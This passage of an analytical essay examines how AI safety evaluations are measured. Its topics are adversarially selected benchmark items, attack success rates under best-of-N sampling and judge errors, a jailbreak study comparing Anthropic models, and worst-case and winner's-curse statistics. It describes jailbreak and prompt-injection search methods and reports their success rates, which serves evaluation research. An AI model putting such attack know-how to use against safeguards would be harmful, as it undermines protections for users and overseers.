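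They expected the objection about overfitting and had several replies. The organisers can replace the selector after every round, so that writers move on to the weaknesses of newer models. The organisers can also use several selectors with different architectures, and score models on every round, perhaps giving older rounds less weight, along with good ordinary test sets. They answer "Obviously, we can't" to the question of how to allow for future models that have not yet been selectors, but they hope that a varied group of good models comes close enough.

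Their best evidence comes from a project on detecting hate speech. Over four rounds, trained analysts wrote posts to fool a classifier, and the team retrained it on those posts. The final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models originally tested on it. Because HateCheck was an outside test, selection can't explain the gain. The result shows that the posts were useful for training, but not that they compare models fairly.

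Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, think the comparison is unfair when one of the models helped to pick the items. A new model can do well on such a set by making fewer errors than the model that helped to pick it, or merely by making different errors, since the set leaves out the items that would expose them. Developers therefore have a reason to build models that are "different without being better". The selection also removes items that the old model handles well, so the set can miss a new model's failures, as in the earlier example of 10,000 prompts.

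The Dynabench argument about the worst case has the same problem. The items are close to the worst case for the model that helped to pick them. For any other model they are just hard items, and that model may do worst on different ones.

Changing the selector between rounds helps with this, but *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) found limits to how much it can help. In its mathematical model, developers train a classifier, people find its errors, and the errors go into the data for the next round. If training were perfect, no classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistakes. No two would then share an error, so a majority vote of three would always be right.

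In practice, each trained classifier has some error rate, ε. Three rounds can then reduce the majority vote's error to the order of ε², so a 5% error rate might fall to roughly 0.25%. Further rounds may not reduce it any more, because later classifiers may fail on cases that earlier ones had learned. If some labels are wrong, the later rounds fill up with mislabelled items, for the reasons given in the section on judges. Running several of these sequences and combining their results can reduce the error to the order of ε³, but this is much harder to organise.

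The theorem shows only that stalling is possible, although simulations on two real datasets also stalled. It is also more about training better models than ranking existing ones. But it gives reason to doubt Kiela and colleagues' hope that repeated rounds will eventually remove every bias.

### What an evaluator can do about it

We can compare the remedies by adding a third model, C, to the opening example. C also fails 50 of the 1,000 prompts. It shares 25 of these failures with A and 25 with B, and all three models fail 15 of the prompts. The table shows how often each model fails under different ways of choosing the items. A fair method would give all three models the same failure rate.

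| Items in the set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that A failed | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Items that C failed | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Items that A or B failed | 67% | 67% | 47% |
| Items that both A and B failed | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Items that A or B failed, leaving out each model's own contributions | 50% | 50% | 47% |

An evaluator who wants to compare only models A and B can fairly use items that a third model, C, failed, as long as C has as much in common with A as with B. If C were an earlier version of A, the set would count against A. If C is weak, strong models may find the items easy. RoBERTa correctly answered 58% of the questions written against BiDAF, an older and weaker model, close to the 63% that non-experts answered correctly. Models strong enough to avoid this problem are usually the ones that everyone wants to compare. An evaluator can also collect items without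 using a model to select them. Scale AI mostly did this by having people write prompts without targeting any model, but a set made this way includes more items that every model passes.

Using both A and B as selectors treats them equally, but C looks safer than both, although it isn't. C's advantage is larger if an item is kept only when every selector fails it, as with the exact-answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In either case, models that weren't used as selectors have an advantage over those that were, so a new model's lead over the selectors is weaker evidence of greater safety than its lead over another new model.

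Phang and colleagues suggest combining a varied group of selectors, but add that this costs more and still leaves too many items that people disagree about. Taking the selectors from different developers may also add less variety than it appears to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. High overlap makes a comparison fairer, since the items one model fails are then hard for the others too. The comparison becomes less fair when some models overlap with the selectors much more than others do.

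The evaluator can leave out a model's own contributions by scoring A only on the items that B failed, and B only on the items that A failed. Items that both models failed must stay in. If the evaluator dropped everything that A had failed, A would be left with 25 items that it passes and would get a perfect score. The evaluator should therefore drop an item for A only if no other selector failed it.

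This method also works when the models are not equally safe. Suppose B fails 100 prompts instead of 50, and 40 of them are among A's 50. On A's failures, A scores 100% and B 80%, so the safer model looks worse. With the own contributions left out, A fails 40 of B's 100 items (40%) and B fails 40 of A's 50 (80%). B comes out twice as likely to fail, which is correct. It holds for models with random answers as well. If pA and pB are the two models' failure probabilities on an item, the expected rates are

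A on B's failures = E[pA·pB] / E[pB]

B on A's failures = E[pA·pB] / E[pA]

and dividing the first by the second leaves E[pA] / E[pB], the ratio of their failure rates on the whole pool.

For this to work, both models must have answered the same pool of items, and the evaluator must have recorded which model failed which item. If separate teams wrote prompts against each model, the more skilled team's prompts would be harder, and the ratio would partly reflect the teams' skill. With three or more models, each also gets a slightly different set of items, which is why C's figure in the table is 47% instead of 50%. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing models two at a time on items that neither of them selected.

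**Reporting results by selector.** The simplest remedy is to publish a separate score for each selector's items, as in the table of BERT and RoBERTa results. This doesn't correct the scores, but it lets readers see whether a ranking depends on whose failures went into the set. If one model is ahead on every selector's items, including those chosen from its own failures, the lead is reliable. If the order reverses, as it did for BERT and RoBERTa, readers can't tell from the set which model is better.

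OpenAI could do this with its Production Benchmarks. It built them around conversations that its existing models handled poorly, so some of the older models in its tables are like A and B, and each new release is like C. Part of a new model's improvement may come from the fact that its own failures weren't used to pick the conversations. OpenAI could estimate how much if it had labels showing which model's failure led to each conversation being included.

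Bowman and Dahl would keep adversarial items out of the main test set. They propose occasional competitions in which people attack each model separately and compare how hard it is to find valid failures, so that no model has to answer items chosen for another. Nie and colleagues' records suggest what the results would look like. Their writers averaged 3.4 tries per passage in the first round, against BERT, and 6.4 in the second, against a stronger RoBERTa. But the organisers had also raised the limit from five tries to ten, which would have increased the average even if the two models had been equally hard to fool.

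## Can attack success rates be compared when each model was attacked by its own search?

Much jailbreak testing already attacks each model separately, as Bowman and Dahl propose. The evaluator starts with a list of attack goals, such as getting a model to write a phishing email, and searches for prompts that achieve them on each model, so the tests for two models may have no prompts in common. The attack success rate is the share of goals that the judge counts as achieved within the allowed number of attempts.

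Truong and colleagues pointed out that when each model is attacked by its own search, the attack success rate depends on the attacks as well as the model, so a lower rate may only mean that the attackers tried less hard.

### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, like a survival rate in a drug trial. Three-year survival on an old drug can't be validly compared with two-year survival on a new one, however many patients took part. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that red teamers often make similarly invalid comparisons.

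An evaluator can avoid this by first writing down a three-part threat model. The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful. The goal distribution is the mix of harmful requests that attackers might make. The conditions specify the attack, including what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed. Together these define the probability that the attack achieves a goal drawn at random from the mix, which the measured success rate estimates. In a test, the judge stands in for the success criterion and a finite list of requests stands in for the goal distribution.

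Two success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate accurately estimates its own probability. Collecting more data doesn't fix a failure of either requirement, because it only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number.

Neither requirement means that the models must get the same prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic speech in Canada, where an evaluator needs a single definition of toxicity but different prompts in English and French. Identical prompts don't guarantee a valid comparison either, since one developer may have trained its model on them. A separate search for each model can therefore be legitimate.

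### One success in 392 attempts

The rule for combining attempts can change a success rate more than the attack does. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If one success is enough, an attack that works 1% of the time scores 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds. Over ten attempts, an attack that works 90% of the time would score 35% under that rule and practically 100% if one success were enough.

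The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 chat model and 31% for a rival attack. They collected one response to each request for the rival attack but 392 for their own, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the best of the 392 for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given the rival 392 chances too, using prompts produced during its search.

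They also reran part of the experiment, collecting 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at every setting. On the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at almost every setting, changing only when the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was very high. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the answers became more random. At low temperature, the model either nearly always complied with a request or nearly never did. At higher temperatures, some requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, while others became less likely to succeed, so the average barely moved, but 49 tries turned many of the small chances into successes.

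A success rate for single attempts doesn't determine the rate for many. Suppose two models each fail 1% of single attempts on average. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the goal, while the second fails half the time on 2% of the goals and never on the rest. After 392 attempts per goal, attackers will have achieved about 98% of their goals against the first model and 2% against the second.

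Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a formula. They describe how the chance of success varies between goals with a beta distribution, a family of curves with two shape parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts, N,

success rate ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. If many goals have almost no chance of success, α is small and the rate climbs slowly. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that the team used in a simulation, attackers achieve 9% of goals on the first attempt, 73% within 100 attempts and 89% within 1,000. If every goal had the same 9% chance, 100 attempts would achieve practically all of them. In their experiments on real models, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000, and were off by 1.7 percentage points on average,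 compared with 12.0 for a simpler method.

Anthropic's figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, show a similar slow climb for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the conditions matter at least as much as the number of attempts.

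Extra attempts can also make an elaborate attack look better than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each tried about 50 times per request, with plain requests sent once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a very high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. Chu's best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model, with a different judge, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

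Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect without raising the temperature. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none of their three automatic judges found a success. With 100 responses per request, the judges found successes on 50%, 80% and 100% of the requests, while an informal check by hand found them on about 42%. The judge that reported 100% counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, including incoherent ones.

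### Errors that affect one model more than another

A longer search gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, as described earlier. Giving every model the same number of attempts and the same judge doesn't make their success rates fully comparable, because a judge can make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's responses. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, only because the judge flags the second model's responses more readily. It catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model.

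Published results suggest that such differences can be large. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one attack on two Claude models and scored the results with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. They also noticed that both judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

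Evaluators should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each model. They can then correct each model's success rate by using its own error rates in the formula from the section on judges.

**Requests that aren't harmful** also make a model look unsafe when it answers them. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a category called Political Activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it for one, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. They also warn against comparing categories. If the requests about adult content are easy to exploit and those about hate speech are hard, the success rates reflect the choices of whoever wrote the requests more than the model's weaknesses.

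### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The attacks pursued the same 7,826 harmful requests against each model but used different prompts. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the prompts, using two methods that Franco ran in full against all three targets. In the adaptive search, the attacker revised its prompts in response to the target's replies. In the persuasion attack, it reworded the request once, without seeing any reply. A panel of five models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the response was harmful.

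| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive search, attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Each attempt in the adaptive search is a whole search aimed at one goal, so these rates are not the chance that a single prompt works.

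The adaptive search succeeded on 8.75% of goals against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against Fable 5. But Fable 5 returned empty responses much more often. The published rates imply that Fable 5 replied in about 52% of adaptive attempts and Fable 5.1 in about 73%, counting any text as a reply, including a written refusal. Among attempts with a reply, the gap was narrower, with success rates of 12.1% against Fable 5.1 and 9.7% against Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came largely from returning empty responses, but that its advantage under persuasion was real.

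The rates over all attempts measure how often attackers get what they want, since an attack has failed if the model doesn't reply. The adjusted rates measure only how often the model's replies are harmful, and they can make a good defence look bad. Suppose two models each give a harmful response on 50 of 1,000 goals. One refuses the other 950 in writing, while the other refuses 450 and stays silent on 500. Their adjusted rates are 5% and 10%, although attackers succeeded equally often against both. The two models also replied to different attempts, so the adjusted comparison no longer covers the same goals.

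*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports a similar conditional rate for AI agents, counting successful attacks only among cases where the agent completed its original task. Such rates are a useful supplement. For instance, if some of the empty responses came from a faulty connection, it would be right to exclude them.

Franco used a different attacker for each of the two Fable models, which further weakens the comparison between them. Fable 5.1 was added to the study some months after the other models, and by then a newer open-weight model had replaced the original attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target and found that more capable attackers succeeded more often. Some of Fable 5.1's higher failure rate could therefore come from the new attacker.

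Franco acknowledges this and offers reasons to think the attacker can't explain everything. One is that a stronger attacker should have raised both methods' success rates about equally, whereas the gap is far larger for persuasion. But a newer model might be much better at writing persuasive requests and no better at searching. Franco also puts the adjusted gap under adaptive search at "exactly zero", but it is 2.3 points in the study's own results. The better argument is that the adaptive search's success rate on child-safety goals fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1, which a stronger attacker wouldn't cause.

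The model that scored replies to guide the adaptive search also changed. The panel confirmed 60% of the successes the scorer flagged against Fable 5 and 94% of those flagged against Fable 5.1. These shares imply that the searches flagged about 8.4% and 9.3% of goals, respectively, so most of the gap in confirmed success rates appeared only after the panel's review. Fable 5.1's harmful replies may have been more clear-cut. Or the first scorer may have flagged borderline replies too readily, ending some searches before they found a reply the panel would have confirmed. Under persuasion, the scorer stayed the same but the confirmed share still rose from 54% to 72%, so the change of scorer is probably not the whole explanation.

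Franco argues that using the same panel to judge every model preserves the gaps between their attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this holds only if the panel makes the same errors on each model. Varying the number of votes required to count an attack as successful partly tests this. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold from one vote to five, but Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough. Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts by hand on a large scale.

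The test may also have measured more than the models' training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company's Fable models have added safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The two attacks together succeeded on 9.2% of cybersecurity attempts against Opus 4.8, but only 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. The safeguards may account for part of that difference, and perhaps for some of the empty responses. The cause of the difference matters to someone who wants to know which model is better trained, though not to a customer choosing between the products.

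The persuasion result is the best evidence that Fable 5.1 is easier to break than Fable 5, since a change of attacker alone seems unlikely to produce a fourteenfold difference. The adaptive search also suggests that Fable 5.1 is easier to break, but the size of that gap is very uncertain. Franco has not yet run the newer attacker and scorer against Fable 5, which would show how much of the gap remains.

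### A frozen set or a separate search for each model

The alternative is to search once, keep the prompts that work, and give every model the same ones. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran existing attacks on four small open-weight models and kept 500 prompts, favouring those that worked on the most models. The most effective set succeeded 81.8% of the time, on average, against ten models not used to build it. The paper argues that separate searches use uneven amounts of computing power, and that small changes in how a search is set up can greatly change the results. A fixed set avoids both problems and takes much less computation to run on each new model.

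A frozen set may favour models unlike its selectors (see the previous section), but the effect was small here. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the set without selectors from one model family, success rates against other models in that family fell by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. But the rate for the most robust of those models fell by a fifth, from 7.0% to 5.6%.

A frozen set of attack prompts can support the claim that model B resists those particular attacks better than model A does. This is useful because many attackers copy prompts that worked elsewhere. A developer can also use the set to check whether an update has reopened an old weakness. The set's main limitation is that it contains no prompts developed against B, so it doesn't show how well B would resist an attacker who studied its replies and adjusted their prompts.

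Running a separate search against each model supports the claim that a given attacker with a given budget achieves fewer goals against B than against A. This comparison is closer to the threat from a determined attacker, but the result depends on how well the attacker suits each target. Panfilov and colleagues gave their attackers up to 25 attempts at each of 50 goals. Success rates dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A more capable model may therefore look safer mainly because the attacker is too weak for it, and it could lose that advantage against a stronger attacker. However, four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, so capability doesn't fully explain the success rates.

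Whether two searches used equal effort also depends on the unit used to measure it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two searches can collect the same number of responses but use very different amounts of computing power, because they also run other models to write and score prompts. In one of their tests, changing the number and arrangement of attempts changed which of two attacks did better against the same model. The evaluator should measure effort by the resource that limits the attacker in the threat model. That is probably the number of prompts if the provider will soon suspend the attacker's account, and it is computing time if the attacker runs a downloaded model on their own hardware.

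An evaluator who has the resources for both designs can run a search against each model and then try each search's prompts on the other model. If both searches achieve equally many goals but few of the prompts work on both models, the models are equally easy to break for an attacker who can search, but a frozen set built against one model would make the other look safer.

Repeating the searches with several attackers shows whether one model still looks safer when the attacker changes. If model B is safer against one attacker and model A against another, no single success rate can show which model is safer, and the evaluator has to say which attacker matters.

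## Which worst case is being measured?

An evaluator can truthfully report a worst-case failure rate of 60%, 13.6% or 2% for the same model on the same prompts, because "worst case" has several meanings. In a pool of 1,000 prompts, for example, the model might have a failure probability of 0.1% on 900 prompts, 2% on 90 and 60% on the other 10, an average of 0.87%. We assume for now that the evaluator knows these probabilities exactly.

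### Five quantities called the worst case

The simplest meaning is the highest failure probability of any prompt,

max p(x)

which is 60% here. It matters most when an attacker already knows the best prompt and can keep using it. In reality the pool is every prompt that anyone could write, so nobody can calculate the true maximum.

What evaluators can report is the highest failure probability found within a search budget. If S(B) is the set of prompts that a search tries with budget B, this is

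max p(x) over the prompts x in S(B)

A search that tries 50 of the 1,000 prompts at random has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten worst, and the highest value it finds averages about 25%. With 300 prompts, that average rises to 58%. A more efficient search would reach the same value with fewer prompts, so the highest value found depends on the search method as well as the model.

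The tail average is the mean failure probability over the worst stated share of prompts. Finance specialists call it conditional value at risk. If the N prompts are in order from worst to best, and α is the share, then

tail average = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n, with n = αN

The worst 5% of the pool is 50 prompts, ten at 60% and forty at 2%, which average 13.6%. The worst 1% average 60% and the worst 10% average 7.8%, so a tail average means little unless the evaluator states what share of the pool it covers.

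"Worst case" can also mean the worst group of prompts, such as the harm category with the highest failure rate:

max over groups g of the average p(x) in g

Suppose the pool is divided into ten categories of 100 prompts. If every category has the same mix of prompts, each has a failure rate of 0.87%. If one category contains all 100 of the harder prompts, its failure rate is 7.8%, even though the model is the same and the prompts have only been grouped differently.

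Finally, an evaluator can run each prompt k times and count it as failed if any of the attempts fails. The score is the average over the pool of

1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ

The previous section's rule for combining attempts gives 2.0% for four attempts and 17% for 100. At 100 attempts, nearly half of the failed prompts are ones the model passes on 99.9% of attempts.

### Worst cases as changes in usage

Four of these quantities leave out how often people send each prompt, and so does the tail average when every prompt counts equally. Distributionally robust evaluation brings usage back in. The evaluator states a set Q of usage distributions that might occur, and reports the highest risk under any of them:

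worst-case risk = max over q in Q of Σ q(x) · p(x)

Suppose Q contains two mixes. In one, people send all 1,000 prompts equally often, and the risk is 0.87%. In the other, attackers have found the ten worst prompts, so these make up 10% of traffic instead of 1%, and the easiest prompts make up correspondingly less. The risk is then about 6.3%, and this is the figure to report.

Several of the earlier definitions are special cases. If Q contains every possible distribution, the result is the maximum, because all the traffic can move to the single worst prompt. If Q contains one distribution for each harm category, the result is the worst category's rate. If no prompt's share of traffic can grow more than twentyfold, the result is the average over the worst 5%. Choosing a worst case therefore means choosing how far usage might shift. An evaluator can ask people who know the product whether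 a twentyfold shift is plausible, which is an easier question to ask than whether 5% is the right tail.

### What one scoring error does

Now suppose that the judge wrongly fails one of the 900 easiest prompts every time, so that its failure probability appears to be 100%.

| Quantity | Correct scores | One prompt wrongly at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.87% | 0.97% |
| At least one failure in four attempts | 2.0% | 2.1% |
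| Worst of ten categories with the same mix | 0.87% | 1.9% |
| Average over the worst 5% | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| Highest of 50 random prompts, on average | 25% | 29% |
| Maximum | 60% | 100% |

The error barely changes the mean but takes the maximum all the way to 100%. Robust statistics is the field that studies how much a few bad observations can change an estimate. Its best-known model, from Huber's work in 1964, treats the data as a mixture:

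F = (1 − ε)G + εH

G is the distribution of good observations, H is the unknown distribution of bad ones, and ε is the share of bad ones, 0.1% in the example.

An observation's influence is how much the estimate changes per unit of contamination at that observation's value, when the contamination is small. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives bounded influence as a condition for robustness to small contamination. The mean and the tail average meet this condition because a failure probability can't exceed 100%. One bad prompt can move the mean by at most 1/N and the tail average by at most 1/(αN), which for the worst 5% is twenty times the limit for the mean. The maximum doesn't meet the condition, because one bad prompt can raise it to 100% however large the pool is.

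The breakdown point is the share of observations that have to be bad before an estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. With measurements such as incomes, one absurd value is enough to ruin the mean, while ruining the median takes about half the values. Failure rates can't exceed 100%, so a threshold version is more useful here. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines it as the smallest share of observations that someone would have to change to move an estimate by a stated amount. In our example, moving the estimate by 5 percentage points takes 51 wrong prompts for the mean, three for the average over the worst 5%, and one for the maximum.

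The median would take 490. But the median is 0.1%, and it would still be 0.1% if the model failed the ten worst prompts every time. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) explains that most robust methods generally work by identifying outlying cases and reducing their influence. That is sensible when outliers are probably mistakes, but in a safety test they may be the failures the evaluator was looking for. Dropping the worst 5% of prompts before averaging, a standard precaution elsewhere, would remove all ten dangerous prompts and lower the failure rate from 0.87% to 0.2%.

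A statistic that is sensitive to rare real failures is just as sensitive to rare scoring errors, because both appear in the data as the same number. The problem gets worse as the tail gets smaller. If the judge consistently misreads ten of the easy prompts (1% of the pool), the average over the worst 5% rises from 13.6% to 33%. If it misreads 5% of the pool, the whole tail could consist of errors.

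The evaluator needs information from outside the scores, most obviously from a person reading the responses. The worst 5% of this pool is only 50 prompts, and reading them would remove the false alarms, though not the failures that the judge missed. In most cases I would report a hand-checked tail average rather than the maximum, because one remaining mistake has a limited effect on an average. The maximum is still the right quantity for a failure so serious that one prompt is enough, but then somebody has to verify that prompt very carefully.

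### The worst of twenty categories

So far the evaluator has known every failure probability, but real evaluators have to estimate them. Suppose a model is tested on 20 harm categories with 100 prompts each, and its true failure rate is 2% in every category. The number of failures will vary by chance, and the worst category will show about five on average. An evaluator who then reports "5% in the worst category" is reporting a figure more than twice the true rate, and the difference is due to chance. There is also a 94% chance that at least one category shows no failures.

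Reporting the most extreme of several noisy estimates as if it were the only one creates a bias called the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Because of a closely related effect, regression to the mean, the category that scored worst will probably score better when it is tested again.

The bias grows as the evaluator divides the test more finely. With 10 categories of 100 prompts each, the worst category shows about 4.4% on average, and with 40 it shows about 5.5%. Comparing two models' worst categories is therefore unfair if one company used a longer list of harms. Adding prompts to each category reduces the bias, but slowly. With 400 prompts in each of the 20 categories, the worst still shows about 3.4%.

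Even when one category really is worse, the test may not identify it. If 19 categories have a true failure rate of 2% and one has a rate of 6%, the worse category has more observed failures than any other only about 57% of the time.

Testing the apparent worst category again on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate of that category's failure rate. But another category may actually be worse, so the estimate tends to understate the worst rate. The same thing happens with the tail average. If the evaluator runs each of our 1,000 prompts once, the model fails about nine. The apparent worst 50 prompts are those nine and 41 others, with a failure rate of about 17%. When the evaluator reruns the same 50, the rate drops to about 8%. The true tail average is 13.6%, and the rerun falls below it because the first run missed about four of the ten dangerous prompts. Running every prompt many times before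 choosing the worst would bring both estimates closer to the true average.

### Correcting a leaderboard

Two papers from 2026 try to correct the winner's curse in language model evaluation. Both concern capability tests, where the extreme score is the best one.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct leaderboards. The score at the top is too high on average, because a model gets there partly by being good and partly by being lucky with the tasks. They define the bias at rank k as the expected difference between the observed score of whichever model lands there and that model's true score, and estimate it with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test by drawing tasks from the existing results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, it works like this:

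1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the models on those tasks and note the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
4. Do this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500), because a full-size test is less noisy than a small one.

Each sample has fewer tasks than the full set of 500 because the standard bootstrap, which uses samples of 500, can fail when models are nearly tied. Each sampled task keeps every model's result, which preserves the tendency of models to fail the same tasks.

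Two systems were tied for first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025. Each of the two leaders finished first in about 30% of the redrawn tests, and the third-place system did so in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 systems in the top tier.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest corrections were on sets with 50 tasks. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks, for the same reason that the figure for the worst harm category fell slowly.

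To test the method, they ranked the models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. On average, the winner's score was too high by 2.38 points before the correction and off by 0.73 points in either direction after it. So the correction removes most of the bias, but not all, and can overcorrect. It accounts only for luck in which tasks the test contains, not for the variation that new responses from the same model or a second run of the judge would add.

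The idea also applies to harm categories, with some changes. Because the categories don't share prompts, an evaluator would redraw prompts separately within each one, then find the worst category in each redrawn test. I would trust the result less than on a leaderboard because safety failures are often rare. A category with no failures in the original test has none in any redrawn test, so it always looks perfectly safe in the bootstrap. In the example with a true failure rate of 2%, that would happen to about 13% of the categories.

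On a capability leaderboard, this bias makes the winner look better than it is, whereas in a safety test it makes the worst category look more dangerous than it is. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model might prefer to leave the bias in as a margin of caution. Evaluators should remove it when they use the number as a baseline for judging a later fix.

### Correcting the best of several configurations

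The other paper concerns tuning, in which a developer tries many prompts and settings for the same model and reports the best. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish two questions about the result. One is which configuration happened to score highest on the test items. The other is how well a configuration would do on new items if somebody ran the whole search with budget B and used what it returned. The answer to the second question is

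θ(B) = E[score on a new item of the configuration that a budget-B search returns]

where the average covers the search's own randomness as well as the new item.

Their method starts after the search ends. The evaluator freezes a shortlist of configurations and takes a separate set of test items. One part of the set determines each configuration's weight, and the other provides the scores. The evaluator repeats this with different splits and averages the results. They tried it on mathematics and law questions with 11 open-weight models and two tuning methods. The top score on the shortlist was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while their method's estimate was within 0.2 points of it.

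Much of that gap, however, reflects a real difference between the best configuration and the average one rather than luck. The reference value comes from a rule that spreads its weight over the shortlist instead of picking one configuration. With the setting used in the main experiments, a configuration that scores 10 percentage points higher gets only about 10% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with performance on new items under its own rule, the average errors were nearly the same, at 0.22 points for reporting the top score and 0.24 for their method. The winner's curse was therefore small in these experiments, but in their simulations it grew with the number of configurations searched.

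For a safety evaluator, the configurations are attacks. Suppose 20 jailbreak templates each work on 30% of harmful requests, and the evaluator tries each on 50 requests. If the results are independent, the strongest template will appear to work on about 42%. The evaluator can avoid this overestimate by freezing the list of templates, choosing the strongest on one set of requests, and measuring its success rate on another. Averaging the success rates of all 20 templates would be wrong here, because an attacker will use the one that works best.

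Choosing a single winner makes the uncertainty harder to estimate. In one simulation with nearly tied candidates, 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time. The method also needs a fixed shortlist, which doesn't exist if the attacker invents a new prompt for every request. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

### Right every time

Humanity's First Exam, Google's set of elementary questions, shows how much a score can fall when a model has to be right every time. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations that keep the same logic but change details such as the wording, objects or layout. A model attempts each prompt four times and gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The worst case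 measured here is therefore the worst of several repeats across four versions of a question.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. When they had to be right across all the repeats and variations, they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). The weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

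GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on a single try and getting all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If its mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every prompt, the second figure would have been only about 70%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96–98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if small errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step and with independent errors, a model fails more than half of tasks once they reach 23 steps. When errors are concentrated, a model will reliably complete many long tasks and fail others almost every time.

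Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models usually misjudged a position or path, or miscounted objects. Giving them more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on text questions.

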